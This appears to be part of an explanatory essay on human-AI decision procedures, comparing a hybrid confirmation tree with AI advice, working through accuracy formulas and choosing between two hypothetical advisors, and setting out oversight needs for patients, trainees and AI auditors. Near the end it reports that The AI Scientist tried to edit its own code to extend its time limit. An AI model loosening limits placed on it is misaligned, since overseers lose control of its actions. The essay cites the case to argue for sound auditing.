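| AI wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

People tend to keep their first answer after seeing contrary advice, whether the advice is good or bad. A tie-breaker has no earlier answer to defend, so the tree accepts more of the AI's correct answers and more of its wrong ones. The tree is more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

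Where the AI was wrong, the tree was 12 points less accurate than advised people and 17 points less accurate than people working without AI, which is a serious drawback for oversight. A hospital that wants as many correct diagnoses as possible might choose the tree, but one that mainly wants to catch a rare and disastrous AI error might not.

Berger and colleagues used judgments people had already made without AI to calculate what each possible pair would have decided, rather than running the procedure live. The tree also had an advantage because it included a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the advised person worked alone. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra person. A fairer comparison would give advised people a second opinion equally often.

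Adding explanations to the advice usually did not close the gap. The tree was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons with people who also saw explanations, about equal in two and worse in three. All three losses came from a task of identifying fake hotel reviews, in which people working alone were right only 51% of the time.

The tree fails there because it depends on people's unaided accuracy. If everyone's errors are independent, the AI is right with probability a, and each person is right with probability h, then:

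accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

The first part of the formula covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second and third parts cover cases where only one of them is right and the tie-breaker agrees with that one. The AI judged 87% of the hotel reviews correctly, but the formula puts the tree's accuracy at only about 70%. For the tree to do better than an AI that is right 90% of the time, people must be right more than 75% of the time. If the AI is right 99% of the time, they must be right more than about 91% of the time.

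The procedure may help people maintain that skill, since everyone keeps practising making judgments without seeing advice. Berger and colleagues suggest that it could protect people's thinking from too much AI influence, but they did not test anyone's later skill. People would probably learn more if they also found out which of their answers were wrong.

### The choice between X and Y

For the two invented advisors from the start, the break-even point is easy to calculate. X's users are right 95% of the time with it and 60% without it, and Y's users 85% and 80%. If people make a share *f* of their decisions without the advisor, their overall accuracy is:

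X: 0.95 − 0.35*f*

Y: 0.85 − 0.05*f*

| Share decided without the advisor | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 85% |
| One tenth | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| One third | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Half | 77.5% | 82.5% |

Y is better once *f* exceeds one third. Few hospitals would switch their software off that often, so on these figures most should buy X.

But the formula treats all errors as equally harmful. Mistakes could do more harm when doctors have to work without the advisor, as they may during a power cut or with an unusual patient. If an unaided error does ten times as much harm as an aided one, Y becomes the better choice once *f* exceeds about 5%. If an unaided error does only a tenth as much harm, because doctors switch the advisor off for routine cases, *f* must exceed 83%.

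The formula also ignores which cases people get wrong. Amin and colleagues give an example in which one patient in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. If only one of them has assessed a patient, a flag means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%. But if the doctor learned from the AI and flags exactly the same patients, the chance stays at 6.5%. The doctor's unaided accuracy is the same in both cases, but a doctor who makes the same errors as the AI is little use as a check on it.

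Doctors may also make extra mistakes while they learn to work with Y. If they make 100 extra mistakes and later make half of their decisions alone, Y's 5-point advantage will take another 2,000 decisions to make up for those mistakes. Doctors who leave the hospital or forget what they learned may never reach that point. A hospital can reduce the harm by training doctors on old cases, where mistakes don't hurt anyone.

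A hospital can't avoid the choice by using the hybrid confirmation tree instead. Assuming independent errors and a separate AI that is right 90% of the time, the tree would be right about 93% of the time if Y's users staffed it, but about 79% if X's users did. With X's users, the hospital would do better to let the AI decide alone.

### A patient, a trainee and an auditor

The three approaches lead to different recommendations for different users:

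| User | Accuracy first | Teaching first | Separate judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with a one-off medical question | Give the most reliable answer | Explain how to judge similar questions | For a serious decision, ask a doctor who hasn't seen the AI's answer |
| A trainee doctor | Show the AI's recommendation on every case | Have the trainee answer first, then explain any mistake | Let a senior doctor settle disagreements between trainee and AI |
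| An AI auditor | Give the auditor the strongest checking tools | Train and test the auditor without the audited system | Have the auditor reach a verdict before reading the system's explanation |

Accuracy should come first for a one-off question, because the person may never face it again. They still need to know when the answer stops applying, for example which symptoms mean they should go to hospital. That information helps them act safely now, even if they later forget it.

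For the trainee, teaching matters more, as long as somebody protects the patients. Berger and colleagues suggest using senior doctors as tie-breakers. Across the five datasets in which the same people judged with and without AI, low performers with a high-performing tie-breaker were 17 points more accurate than low performers with AI advice. In a hospital, the trainee would get practice, and the senior doctor would see only the cases on which the trainee and the AI disagreed. Nobody would notice when both made the same mistake, so the senior doctor should also check a random sample of the cases on which they agreed. The second nutrition experiment showed that answering before seeing the AI's advice isn't enough for learning, so the trainee also needs an explanation of what they got wrong.

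An auditor needs independent judgment but doesn't have to match the audited system at its own task. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes an early version of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's research system. When its experiments ran over their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. An auditor could catch this without being a better scientist than the AI, but would need a record of what it did, because the final results might look good.

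Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. They conclude that effective oversight requires knowing what a system can and can't do, seeing its actions, controlling its behaviour, and being able to intervene in time. Training can supply the knowledge, but the auditor depends on the companies that build and use the system for most of the rest, so even a highly skilled auditor without access to the records will miss the altered time limit.

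A suitable test would plant faults in the records of an AI's work and count how many the auditor finds without that AI's help. Lin and colleagues' standard of independence doesn't forbid other tools, such as a second AI or debate, which has helped some judges while they had access to it. But if the second AI shares the first one's faults, the auditor may miss them too, so the planted faults should include some that neither AI can detect.
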